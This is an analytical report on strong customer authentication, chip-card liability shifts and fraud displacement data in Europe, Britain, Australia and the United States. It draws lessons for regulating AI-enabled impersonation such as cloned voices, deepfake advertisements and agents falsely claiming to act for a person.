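# Lessons from mandated payment authentication for regulating AI-enabled impersonation

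## How payment authentication rules work and what AI impersonation is

Payment authentication is how a bank or card network checks that a payment comes from someone entitled to make it. For decades these checks were weak. A shop assistant compared two signatures, or an online shop asked for the numbers printed on the card. In the early 2000s, card networks and governments began to mandate stronger checks, first with chips in cards at the till and later with two-factor checks online. An authentication mandate is a rule that either requires a check or makes whoever skips it pay for the resulting fraud.

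Proposals to make AI agents prove whom they act for, or to make AI-generated video carry a mark of its origin, rely on authentication, and payments offer about two decades of experience with it. Authentication, as used here, establishes that a person, device or message is what it claims to be, but a person who passes the check may still have been lied to.

### One online card payment, step by step

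The EU and the UK require strong customer authentication (SCA) for most electronic payments. Payers must prove their identity with two of three factors: something they know, something they have and something they are. The requirement originated in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), the revised Payment Services Directive (PSD2). For example, a woman in Lyon who pays by card for a €240 coat from an online shop in Madrid would normally have to prove her identity this way.

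A shopper paying online types in her card number, expiry date and three-digit security code. These details stay the same for every purchase, so a criminal who has copied them, for example through a fake checkout page, can type them in too, and the shop has little means of telling the criminal from the shopper.

The shop leaves that question to her bank. The shop's payment provider sends a request through 3-D Secure, the card networks' protocol for having a buyer's bank authenticate the buyer. The three domains in the name are the shop and its bank, the buyer's bank, and the network between them. The network uses the card number to identify her bank and forwards the request, along with the amount, the shop's name and details such as the delivery address and the kind of device she is using.

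Her bank now judges how risky the payment looks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which contains the EU's technical standards for SCA, requires this monitoring. It must cover at least the amount, lists of stolen credentials, known fraud patterns, signs of malware and any unusual use of the device or software that the bank supplied. The bank may skip SCA for some payments, including small or low-risk ones, and approve them without asking her anything. To use the low-risk exemption, the bank must have a fraud rate at or below a reference rate, and its real-time analysis must have found no abnormal spending, unfamiliar device or unusual location. She has never bought from this shop before, and the bank decides to ask her to authenticate.

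A notification appears in the banking app on her phone. The phone is her first factor, something she has, because the bank stored a secret key on it when she set up the app. Her fingerprint is the second. The factors must be independent, so that a thief who breaks one has not also broken the other. This is harder when both are on the same phone, so the standards call for separate secure environments inside it and ways to detect tampering. The bank may allow at most five failed attempts in a row and must not reveal which factor was wrong.

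Before a payer touches the sensor to approve a payment, the screen shows her the amount, such as €240.00, and the name of the shop. This is the first step in dynamic linking, which ties an authentication code to one amount and one payee so that nobody can reuse it for another payment. The legal basis is *Article 97 Authentication* of PSD2. The technical standards require that the payer be aware of the amount and the payee, that the code be specific to both, that the code the bank accepts match the amount and payee she originally agreed to, and that any change to either make the code invalid. The UK has its own copy of the rule in *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*, issued by the Financial Conduct Authority, the country's conduct regulator for finance.

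The recitals to the EU standards, which EU Monitor reprints, leave the technique open and mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possibilities. A simple construction is a keyed checksum:

C = MAC(K; amount, payee, n)

Here K is a secret key that only the phone and the bank hold, n is a number that never repeats, and MAC (message authentication code) is a function whose output nobody can compute without K. The phone sends C to the bank, which repeats the calculation and compares the results. If malware changes the payee after she has approved the payment, the results differ and the payment fails. If malware changes the payee before she approves, her phone shows the wrong name, and the protection depends on her reading it. A thief who copies C cannot reuse it, because the bank accepts each code only once.

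Her bank then sends the shop the result, with a cryptographic proof that it authenticated her. The shop's bank attaches the proof to an ordinary payment request, and her bank checks her balance and limits before approving or declining the payment. Payment firms call this last step "authorisation", which can be confusing because in fraud law an "authorised" payment is one the payer consented to.

PSD2 sets how much a cardholder can lose when a payment is fraudulent. She may have to bear up to €50 if someone used a lost or stolen card, and the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If her bank did not require SCA, she bears nothing unless she committed the fraud herself. Article 74 also requires a shop, or a shop's bank, that fails to accept SCA to compensate the cardholder's bank for the damage. Under card network rules, the cardholder's bank generally bears the loss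 if the shop used 3-D Secure and the bank authenticated the buyer. The shop generally bears it if it skipped the protocol or asked for an exemption.

### Chip and magnetic stripe

The two ways of paying with a card in a shop also differ in whether they use fixed data or a fresh code. A magnetic stripe holds the card number, the expiry date and a check value, and transmits the same data at every swipe. A criminal with a small reader hidden in a cash machine can copy the stripe onto a blank card, which a terminal will accept as the original. A chip is a small computer that holds a secret key and never releases it. The terminal sends the chip the amount, the date and a random number. The chip computes a code from these and a running count of its transactions, and the card's bank checks the code. A code recorded from one payment is useless for the next. The chip authenticates only the card, and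 the bank may also ask for a PIN to authenticate the holder. Neither helps when someone types the card number into a website, known as a card-not-present payment, because the chip is not used.

### Legal duties, network rules and liability shifts

| Date | Event | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | Visa and Mastercard move the cost of counterfeit-card fraud in Europe to the side without chip equipment | Liability shift by network rule |
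| October 2015 | The card networks do the same for most shops in the United States | Liability shift by network rule |
| November 2015 | The EU adopts PSD2 | Legal duty, with a liability shift attached |
| January 2018 | PSD2 takes effect in UK law | Legal duty |
| March 2018 | The EU publishes its technical standards for SCA | Legal duty, in detail |
| 14 September 2019 | SCA falls due in law | Legal duty |
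| 31 December 2020 | The EU's grace period for online card payments ends | Enforcement |
| 14 March 2022 | The UK's grace period ends | Enforcement |

A legal duty applies whether or not complying is profitable. Under Article 97, EU member states must ensure that banks apply SCA when a customer logs in to a payment account online, starts an electronic payment or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud. A supervisor can act against a bank that does not, even if the bank would rather cover the losses. A network rule is a contract term. Visa or Mastercard can require banks in its network, and through them shops, to use certain equipment or procedures, under threat of fees or exclusion.

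Under a liability shift, shops can still choose whether to adopt a security check. American shops could keep swiping magnetic stripes after October 2015, and many did, but they became liable for counterfeit fraud that a chip terminal would have stopped. A shop has reason to skip a check whenever pL < c, where p is the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L is the loss that would fall on the shop, and c is the cost of the check per payment, including sales lost when customers give up. Before the shift, the card's bank usually bore counterfeit losses, so L was close to zero for the shop and a chip terminal was a bad investment. The shift raised L, but it gave shops no incentive to prevent losses that fall on others, such as fraud that moves to online retailers once in-store payments are secure.

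The three instruments are often used together. PSD2, for example, imposes a duty to authenticate and, in Article 74, shifts liability to whoever fails to require or accept the check.

The dates in the table also need care. The FCA's *Approach to final Regulatory Technical Standards and EBA guidelines* (2018) set a deadline of 14 September 2019 for every payment firm to comply. Many shops and banks were not ready, and regulators across Europe delayed enforcing the rule for online card payments. Anyone comparing fraud before and after SCA must therefore choose between the date the duty began and the later period when banks started refusing payments.

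The EU is close to replacing much of PSD2 with the Payment Services Regulation, whose rules will apply directly in every member state. The Council, where national governments sit, adopted the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the final vote. The measures would then apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue: adottato quadro servizi di pagamento* (2026).

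### Unauthorised and authorised fraud

Payment fraud is unauthorised when a criminal makes the payment without the account holder's consent, and authorised when the account holder is deceived into making it. Authorised fraud appears in EU statistics as "manipulation of the payer" and is known in Britain as authorised push payment (APP) fraud. A push payment is one that the payer's bank sends on the payer's instruction.

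Deception can occur in both authorised and unauthorised payments, so it does not distinguish them. In *Payment services* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union described a Polish bank's customer who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to confirm the sale, which led to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details there, and the criminal used them to transfer about €700 out of her account. Although she was tricked, the payment was unauthorised because the criminal gave the payment order. The bank refused a refund, arguing that she had been grossly negligent. The Court held that the bank had to refund her by the end of the next business day and could then try to recover the money if it could prove the negligence. A bank can withhold this immediate refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports its suspicion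 to the authorities.

If the same criminal had talked her into sending the €700 herself, she would not have had that right to an immediate refund, because PSD2 protects people against payments they did not make. The Payment Services Regulation narrows this gap for one group, customers tricked by criminals posing as their bank.

Some cases fall between the two. A criminal who already has a victim's card details may start a purchase, phone the victim posing as "the fraud department" and persuade them that tapping "approve" in the app will cancel it. The phone and the fingerprint are genuine, and the screen shows the right amount. Under Article 72 of PSD2, the bank's record that someone used the payment instrument is not necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment. Lawyers can therefore argue such cases either way, and how banks classify them affects the statistics.

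The main type of fraud differs by payment method. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), published jointly by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, covers the European Economic Area. It found that in most card fraud the criminal issued the payment order directly, often with stolen credentials. For credit transfers, manipulation of the payer made up more than half of the value lost to fraud. In *Strengthening the security of European payments*, Beau (2026), First Deputy Governor of the Bank of France, described manipulation as a way around the technical defences of SCA and dated its surge in France to 2021.

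### Three forms of AI-enabled impersonation

AI-enabled impersonation is the use of AI to pass for a particular person or organisation, or for someone's representative. Its several forms differ in what an identity check would have to establish.

One form of AI impersonation is voice cloning, in which software learns the sound of a voice from a recording, sometimes a very short one, and then speaks any text in that voice. In what American police call a distress or grandparent scam, a parent or grandparent hears what sounds like a relative who has had an accident or been arrested and needs money at once. There is also a business version. According to the trade publication PPC Land's account of the FBI's figures for 2025, criminals use chat programs to write emails in the style of a company's chief executive, and may add a call in a cloned voice to back up the instruction to wire money.

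Another is the fake video of a public figure in an advertisement. A celebrity or well-known investor appears to recommend a trading scheme, and people who respond end up in an "investment club" on a messaging service. The fraudster does not need to know anything about the victim, and one video can reach a very large audience. The platform that carries the advertisement, often for a fee, can check who paid for it even if it cannot tell whether the video is fake.

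The last form involves no imitation of a face or voice. An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person or firm, its principal, for example by buying goods or sending messages. Suppose a program contacts an airline on behalf of a passenger, as it claims, and asks the airline to cancel a ticket and refund the fare to a different card. The airline has to find out whether the passenger authorized the program and, if so, whether that authority covered cancelling tickets. A program with the passenger's stolen password would look much like one the passenger had sent. As people come to use agents routinely for such errands, the request alone stops being suspicious.

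Payment authentication applies differently to each of these forms. A cloned voice or a fake endorsement usually persuades the victim to send the money personally, which makes the fraud authorised, and SCA will correctly confirm that the account holder approved the payment. SCA authenticates the customer to the bank, but a grandparent who gets a call from a cloned voice needs proof of who is calling. A cloned voice can also trick someone into revealing a password, and a payment the fraudster then makes with it is unauthorised fraud. The false agent is closer to the use of a stolen card number, because somebody acts in another person's name without consent, and a check that ties a permission to one action and one recipient would clearly be useful there.

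Impersonation by telephone and letter is much older than AI, which has mainly reduced the effort involved and improved the quality. The FBI (2024) warned that generative AI reduces the time and effort criminals need and corrects human errors that might otherwise serve as warning signs. Beau still described industrialised deepfake attacks as something that could emerge.

### The official counts for 2025

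The best official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports from the public. IC3 first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report on 2025, published in April 2026. According to PPC Land, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints referred to AI, and they accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in losses. In the table, the AI-related losses come from PPC Land and most of the totals come from IC3's summary of 2025 losses by crime type.

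| Crime type | Losses tagged as AI-related | All reported losses | Tagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 1% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Personal data breach | $19 million | $1.3 billion | 1% |
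| Employment fraud | $13 million | $363 million | 4% |
| All complaints | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4% |

Investment fraud accounted for 4,356 of the tagged complaints, about a fifth, and 71 per cent of the tagged losses. The average loss was roughly $145,000 per complaint, compared with about $14,500 for the other tagged complaints. Distress scams, which get the most public attention, accounted for a little over $5 million in losses. People aged 60 and over filed 14 per cent of the tagged complaints and suffered 39 per cent of the losses. The small sum for employment fraud is misleading, because criminals who use a false face or voice in an online job interview are often after access to the employer's network. The IC3's list of crime types has no entry for agents that falsely claim to act for someone.

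These numbers are probably far too low because IC3 analysts attach the AI label only when the person complaining mentions AI. On its data pages, IC3 describes "AI Related" as a descriptor, a label for the tool used, which is available only after another crime type has been selected. A victim who never suspected a cloned voice files an ordinary complaint, and AI use is getting harder to detect. In a July 2026 alert, the FBI warned that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. Victims have even less to notice when a chat program writes a fraudster's messages than when the fraudster uses an AI-generated video.

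The figures may also overstate AI's role. Complainants may blame AI for what a human mimic did, or may mention it because the scheme they paid into advertised an "AI trading" system, which might explain part of the high share in investment fraud. The label also does not show whether the crime would have failed without AI. It seems safe to treat $893 million as the amount that victims themselves connected with AI, but not to treat the 4 per cent as AI's share of fraud.

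Payment records do not help fill the gap. European banks report fraud by payment method, by whether they applied SCA, and by whether the criminal issued the order or manipulated the payer, but they do not report how the criminal manipulated the payer. If a customer wires money after hearing a cloned voice, the bank records manipulation of the payer, just as it would if the caller had impersonated someone without AI.

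## Chip cards: countries compared before and after the switch

Britain began switching from magnetic stripes to chips in 2002, Australia in 2008 and the United States in 2015. A chip stops a criminal from paying with a copied card at a chip terminal, but the criminal may then switch to another channel, place, method or victim, so that losses prevented in shops reappear elsewhere. This movement of fraud when a check blocks one route is called displacement.

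### How to measure displacement

An estimate of displacement needs four quantities: fraud in the channel that the check protects, fraud in the channels it leaves alone, total fraud, and a figure for what would have happened without the check. Banks and regulators publish the first three. The last is a guess, and much of the argument about chip cards is really an argument about that guess. The share of prevented fraud that moved can be written as

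D = (U − U₀) / (P₀ − P)

where P is the fraud recorded in the protected channel after the change, U is the fraud recorded in the unprotected one, and P₀ and U₀ are the amounts that would have occurred anyway. If D is 0, nothing moved. If D is 1, every euro saved in shops was lost somewhere else.

Fraud rates are usually given in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of one per cent, so 10 basis points of fraud is €1 lost for every €1,000 spent. Here is an invented country that switches to chips while its online trade is growing:

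| | Before chips | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| In-store card sales | €1,000 million | €1,000 million |
| In-store fraud | €1.0 million (10 basis points) | €0.4 million (4 basis points) |
| Online card sales | €200 million | €400 million |
| Online fraud | €0.4 million (20 basis points) | €1.0 million (25 basis points) |
| Total fraud | €1.4 million (11.7 basis points) | €1.4 million (10 basis points) |

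In-store fraud fell by €0.6 million and online fraud rose by €0.6 million, so D is 1 if the whole online rise counts as displacement. But online sales doubled, and at the old rate of 20 basis points online fraud would have reached €0.8 million without the switch. That leaves €0.2 million to explain, so D is one third. If the online rate had already been climbing by 2 basis points a year before the switch, it would have reached 24 basis points anyway. The unexplained part would then be €0.04 million and D about 7 per cent, with the same recorded figures in all three calculations.

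Fraud rates can mislead too. Online payments have a higher fraud rate than in-person ones, so the overall rate rises when shoppers move online, even if neither channel becomes more dangerous. If many people start buying groceries online, those low-risk purchases can keep the online rate down even as criminals shift to online fraud.

Criminologists have asked for decades whether preventing other kinds of crime just moves them elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder to commit, for example with better locks. The 102 evaluations that allowed a check for displacement yielded 574 observations. The review found displacement in 26 per cent of them and the opposite, a benefit that spread beyond the protected target, in 27 per cent. Where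 crime did move, the amount tended to be smaller than the amount prevented.

These averages are a reason not to assume that fraud always moves, but they transfer poorly to cards. They reflect how many observations two reviewers coded as having evidence "consistent with" displacement, rather than how much crime moved, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* recommends them only as a general guide. A burglar also has to travel to find another house, whereas someone who holds stolen card details can try a website without travelling. The move online still faces an obstacle, since a copied stripe lacks the three-digit code printed on the card, which many online shops ask for.

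### The early adopters

Britain had nearly finished switching to chip cards by 2006, and France completed a national rollout of chip-and-PIN cards that year (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas 2018, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*). EMV is the chip standard, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King 2019) collects later fraud figures for both countries and for Australia, which in 2013 and 2014 moved liability to shops and banks without chip equipment.

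| | United Kingdom | France | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit fraud | £47.6 million in 2010, £24.2 million in 2017 | 1% of fraudulent domestic payments in 2017 | Rose after the liability shifts, then fell sharply in 2017 |
| Card-not-present fraud, 2017 | £409.4 million | 26.0 basis points | A$476 million |
| All card fraud, 2010 and 2017 | £365.2 million and £566.0 million | | A$204 million and A$561 million |
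| Rate for all card fraud, 2010 and 2017 | 7.4 and 7.0 basis points | 5.4 basis points in 2017, the lowest since 2010 | 3.8 and 7.5 basis points |

Chips reduced counterfeit fraud, as intended, to a small part of the total in all three countries. By 2021 it had fallen to around 0.1 basis points in Australia and France. Card-not-present fraud replaced it as the main type, making up 72 per cent of card fraud in Britain and 85 per cent in Australia in 2017.

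It is harder to say whether chips pushed fraud into card-not-present payments. British card fraud rose by 55 per cent between 2010 and 2017, but card spending rose by about 64 per cent, so the fraud rate fell slightly. King's British series also starts four years after the switch. Australia fits the displacement explanation better, since its overall fraud rate nearly doubled and card-not-present losses jumped in 2014, just after the liability shifts. France fits it worst, because French banks had put chips in all their cards by 1994, before online shopping was common, and online fraud then grew along with online trade. The French online fraud rate fell from 36.4 basis points in 2015 to 26.0 in 2017, as banks and shops added authentication to online payments.

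The best evidence of displacement in King's figures concerns where criminals used copied cards. Australian shops got chip terminals before cash machines got chip readers, because the industry's deadline for the machines was the end of 2016. Counterfeit fraud rose after the shops switched, as criminals used copied cards at cash machines, and in 2017 it fell to its lowest level since the switch began. For British cards, most of the remaining counterfeit fraud happened in person in other countries. In both cases criminals kept using copied cards but moved to machines that still read the magnetic stripe, which was a smaller change than learning to defraud online shops.

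Some fraud may also have moved from cards to online banking, which card statistics don't cover. British losses from criminals breaking into online bank accounts rose from £51.2 million in 2011 to £121.4 million in 2017, and King suggests that these accounts had become easier targets than cards.

### The United States

American card networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that they would shift liability for counterfeit fraud in October 2015. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, a briefing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that the share of in-person card payments made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from under 5 per cent in 2015 to nearly 90 per cent in 2022, for both credit cards and ordinary debit cards.

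The early figures look like a clear case of displacement. In *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The overall fraud rate barely changed, from 13.55 to 13.46 basis points. Growth in online sales does not explain all of the rise in remote fraud, because the remote fraud rate also rose, from 15.45 to 18.71 basis points. If both channels had kept their 2015 rates, each would have lost about $3.8 billion in 2016. With that baseline, the formula above gives a D of about 0.9.

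That figure depends on the remote rate otherwise staying flat, but it was already rising. Gerdes and colleagues also found that the card-not-present rate for debit cards rose by 6.44 basis points between 2012 and 2015, or about 2 a year, when hardly anyone in the United States was paying by chip. If the rate for all cards would have risen by 2 basis points anyway, D drops to about a third. This correction is rough because the 2012 and 2015 estimates come from a different survey. Chips also can't account for the whole improvement in shops, since counterfeit fraud fell by $0.43 billion while in-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion. Gerdes and colleagues warn against inferring much from two years.

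A longer series is available for US debit cards, which run over two kinds of network. Dual-message networks (Visa, Mastercard and Discover) approve and settle a payment in separate messages and have traditionally relied on a signature. Single-message networks, such as STAR, NYCE and Pulse, do both in one message and have traditionally required a PIN. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, calculated online fraud rates for each kind from the Federal Reserve's surveys of large banks, whose cards account for more than two thirds of debit spending.

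On dual-message networks, the online fraud rate rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before the switch. It rose by less than 2 points between 2015 and 2017 and by slightly more than 2 between 2017 and 2019. On single-message networks, it rose from 2.1 to 8.5 before the switch and by less than 3 points in the following two years, then declined. If chips had pushed criminals online, the rate should have risen faster after 2015, but it did not on either kind of network. Even at a constant 14 basis points, the growth in online spending on dual-message debit cards from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021 would have raised annual losses from about $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion.

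The two sets of Federal Reserve figures do not agree well. In the survey of card networks that Gerdes and colleagues used, the online debit fraud rate rose from 14.7 to 17.8 basis points in the year after the switch. That is a larger rise than Hayashi finds over two years in the banks' reports. Credit cards cannot explain the gap, since both figures are for debit. The rate may have spiked in 2016 and fallen back, or the banks and the networks may classify fraud differently.

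The industry argued over the same point at the time. Visa and Mastercard executives told a conference that online fraud was growing in dollars but had not spiked as a share of sales, according to American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong*. The head of a merchants' association disagreed and called online fraud the "low-hanging fruit". Both sides had a stake in the answer, since the networks had imposed the switch and merchants pay for most online fraud. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* still describes card fraud as having shifted from shops to remote payments after chips arrived.

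In-person debit card fraud followed a stranger pattern. The table shows fraud rates in basis points of in-person spending. The 2015 and 2021 rates are Hayashi's, except that the 2021 rate for lost or stolen cards on single-message networks is approximate. The 2023 rates come from applying the same method to the Federal Reserve's latest survey.

| Type of fraud and network | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
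| Counterfeit, dual-message | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Counterfeit, single-message | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Lost or stolen card, dual-message | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Lost or stolen card, single-message | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Up to 2021, the counterfeit fraud rate fell only on single-message networks, after first rising to 4.4 basis points in 2017. On dual-message networks it dipped to 6.6 basis points in 2017 and then returned to its starting level. Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, found that in-person fraud then fell on dual-message networks and rose on single-message ones. From 2015 to 2023 the counterfeit rate fell by about 1 basis point on each type of network, only a small drop for a change that reached nearly 90 per cent of in-person payments. The online fraud rate on dual-message networks kept rising, to about 20 basis points in 2023.

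### Why the American switch achieved less

American cards still carry a stripe, and a terminal that cannot read the chip will usually accept the stripe. Criminals therefore copy stripe data onto cards whose chips they have damaged. Hayashi thinks this may partly explain the return of counterfeit fraud, although the evidence of a surge in copying dates from 2022 and 2023, after most of the rise in counterfeit fraud.

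The stripe cannot be the whole explanation. An American debit card must work on at least two unaffiliated networks, so the same stripe serves both single-message and dual-message networks, but the counterfeit rate on dual-message networks was five times as high in 2021. The PIN is the obvious difference. A criminal who has copied a stripe but doesn't have the PIN can still use it where the terminal asks for a signature or, because the networks dropped the signature requirement in 2018, for nothing at all. The gap already existed in 2015, before most people had used a chip, which also suggests that the PIN accounted for much of it.

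Fraud with lost and stolen cards nearly tripled on dual-message networks, which is also consistent with the lack of a PIN, since a stolen card still has a working chip. Visa's liability shift covered only counterfeit cards, so it gave neither shops nor banks a new reason to ask for a PIN. Britain adopted PINs, but its losses on lost and stolen cards still more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, growing faster than card spending. King links this to the growing number of small payments that need no PIN.

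Hayashi argues that the United States avoided a surge in online fraud because it switched late enough to have defences ready. In the early 2000s online sales were too small to justify much investment in fraud tools. By 2015 American networks, banks and shops were already using several, and the online fraud rate was lower than in Australia and France. The rate stayed above 20 basis points until 2019 in Australia and 2020 in France.

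Hayashi also suggests that criminals had little reason to go online because American shops were still easy to defraud. This explanation and the one based on good online defences both predict a flat online fraud rate after 2015, so the figures to date cannot show which is right. Once American cards no longer have magnetic stripes, the online rate should stay down if good defences were the reason, but fraud should move online if the reason was that shops were easy to defraud.

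### What before-and-after comparisons cannot settle

Within one country nearly everyone switches at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group of shops or banks for comparison. The effect of the switch also has no clear start date, because American criminals had about four years' notice. If some of them went online early, part of the rise in 2013–15 was already displacement, which makes those years a bad baseline for judging later ones. Meanwhile, data breaches put more card numbers on sale, and the number of card-not-present debit payments grew by 34 per cent from 2019 to 2020, during the pandemic.

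Comparing countries does not isolate the effect of each country's switch to chip cards, because fraud crosses borders. While the United States relied on magnetic stripes, criminals could use copied British cards there, so some of Britain's counterfeit losses occurred in the United States. British counterfeit losses fell significantly again in 2016 and 2017, as American shops installed chip terminals. Britain's record therefore partly reflects the American switch.

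Petrol stations come closest to a comparison group, because the card networks delayed their liability shift until October 2020. Hayashi and colleagues gathered data on chargebacks, in which a cardholder's bank takes the money for a disputed payment back from the shop, for a year before other shops' liability shifted and the year after. The stations' in-person fraud losses rose from 1.31 to 5.28 basis points, although their liability had not changed and 99 per cent of their payments by value still used the stripe. Fraud at the pumps must have increased, and Hayashi and colleagues suggest that criminals were exploiting the stripe more heavily while they still could. But criminals who could no longer use copied cards in supermarkets may also have moved to the pumps. In that case the switch itself raised fraud at the stations, so they cannot show what would have happened without it.

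### Who paid after the liability shift

Across all types of shop, merchants' in-person losses on signature-based cards rose from 1.02 basis points to 6.88. The loss was 9.24 basis points on stripe payments and 0.02 on chip payments. This gap does not show that chips prevented almost all fraud, because a shop with a chip terminal passes the loss to the card's bank. Total fraud on stripe payments did not rise over the same period, so most of the increase came from losses shifting from banks to merchants. The samples are imperfect because Hayashi and colleagues relied on payment processors that handled a little over 20 per cent of such transactions in one year and about 30 per cent in the other, and some of the processors differed between the two years.

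| Type of shop | Merchant loss before the shift | Merchant loss after, stripe payments | Chip share of in-person sales after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department and clothing stores | 1.41 | 25.43 | 32% |
| Grocery and drug stores | 0.51 | 12.56 | 46% |
| Travel | 3.25 | 8.96 | 18% |
| Restaurants | 0.98 | 2.99 | 13% |

The shops with the most to lose from fraud adopted chips fastest, as one would expect when a rule works through a shop's own costs. Restaurants, where thieves rarely use counterfeit cards, mostly kept swiping. Some shops had bought chip terminals but still had to pay for counterfeit fraud because the terminals had not yet been certified. Small and medium-sized shops waited longest for certification. In 2016 Visa softened the rule by barring chargebacks for counterfeit payments under $25 and limiting how many a bank could bring for one account.

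The shift was supposed to hurt merchants only until they installed terminals, but their share of debit fraud losses kept growing. According to the Federal Reserve, it rose from 38.3 per cent in 2011 to 49.9 per cent in 2023, while card-issuing banks' share fell from 59.8 to 28.3 per cent. Much of the merchants' increase comes from the growth of online sales. American merchants use 3-D Secure far less than European merchants do, so they bear most online losses. On dual-message networks, banks' online losses stayed at around 4 basis points from 2011 to 2021, while merchants' rose from 10.0 to 13.4. Banks could do more than anyone else to authenticate online buyers, but the rising cost of not doing so fell mainly on merchants.

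Cardholders' share of losses rose from under 2 per cent to 21.8 per cent over the same twelve years, although no regulation or network rule reduced their protection up to 2021. Prepaid cards raise the figure because cardholders bear more than half of the losses on them, but even on ordinary dual-message debit cards cardholders now bear about 14 per cent. Hayashi suggests that banks may have become stricter about refunds, or customers slower to report fraud, but says the cause is unknown.

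## Two-factor checks on online payments: supervisory data and a bank-level study

PSD2 requires payment providers to prevent fraud and to report it, separating fraud on payments that passed strong customer authentication from fraud on payments that skipped it. The national chip card statistics mostly lack this breakdown. Comparing the two fraud rates does not isolate the effect of authentication, because banks choose which payments to check and criminals choose which to attack, so the two groups of payments also differ in other ways.

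### How Europe gathers its fraud figures

Every six months, each bank and other payment provider in the EEA reports to its national authority the value and number of payments and frauds for each payment method. Providers split these totals by whether they applied SCA, the reason if they did not, and whether the other party's provider was in the same country, elsewhere in the EEA or outside it. The national authorities add up the totals and pass them on. The EBA and ECB used six half-years of data, from the start of 2022 to the end of 2024, and included payments with cards issued in the EEA wherever the holders used them.

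Providers began reporting some of this data in 2019, but the figures cover the whole area only from the first half of 2022, a year after the EU's grace period for online card payments ended. There are therefore no area-wide figures from before the grace period ended. The figures are also totals, so they cannot be used to follow a particular card or shop from one regime to the other. Some providers fill in the forms incorrectly. In 2024, providers classed 26 per cent of their remote card payments without SCA as outside the scope of the rule, a share that the EBA and ECB think is suspiciously high. The two authorities revise old figures with each edition, which makes editions hard to compare, and they advise caution about trends over only three years.

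Payment fraud totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, 17 per cent more than in 2023. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion and card payments for €1.3 billion, but the fraud rate was only 0.1 basis points for transfers, against 3.3 for cards, because far more money moves by transfer. Providers applied strong customer authentication (SCA) to 77 per cent of the value of electronic transfers and 64 per cent of the value of electronic card payments.

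### Card payments with and without the check

In 2024, card payments within the EEA had twice the fraud rate without SCA as with it, by both value and number. Where the shop's provider was outside the EEA, the rate without SCA was about three times as high by value and four times by number. The EBA (2025), which released the figures, concluded that SCA remains effective against the types of fraud it was designed to reduce.

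Part of the twofold gap may arise because the data combine in-store and online payments. Chip-and-PIN payments and payments approved in a banking app both count as SCA, while most contactless payments do not. Remote card payments, which are mostly online, had a fraud rate of 9.1 basis points in 2024, 13 times the rate of 0.7 for in-person payments. The group with a larger share of remote payments will therefore have a higher fraud rate even if SCA has no effect.

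The size of this distortion depends on the share of remote spending that goes through SCA, which the EBA and ECB do not publish for the EEA as a whole. In Italy the share was 47 per cent for cards and prepaid e-money combined in the second half of 2021, according to *The security of retail payment instruments* (Cologgi, 2023), a Bank of Italy paper. In France it was 64 per cent of online card spending in 2024, calculated from tables in the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement, the French payment security observatory.

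The table below shows a hypothetical case in which SCA has no effect on fraud, so all remote payments have a fraud rate of 9.1 basis points and all in-person payments a rate of 0.7. The shares of card spending that are remote (28 per cent) and that pass SCA (64 per cent) come from the EBA–ECB data, but neither authority has published this calculation.

| Remote card spending under SCA | Fraud rate with SCA | Fraud rate without SCA | Ratio |
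|---|---|---|---|
| 47 per cent, as in Italy in late 2021 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 64 per cent, as in France in 2024 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

If the whole EEA resembled Italy in 2021, the mixing would produce most of the observed gap even if the check prevented no fraud. If it resembled France, the mixing would produce almost none of it. For online card payments alone, the French rate in 2024 was 26.6 basis points without SCA and 9.1 with it. The gap between the two groups is real, at least in France, but it does not necessarily measure how much fraud SCA prevents.

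### Why the comparison reverses for credit transfers

Credit transfers that passed SCA had a higher fraud rate than those that skipped it. The EBA and ECB say this is because banks apply SCA to the larger and riskier transfers, not because the check is less effective. Many of the transfers that skip it are between a customer's own accounts, or go through secure corporate systems, where the fraud rate is around 0.01 basis points. In addition, most of the money lost to transfer fraud is sent by account holders whom a criminal has deceived, and who pass the check correctly.

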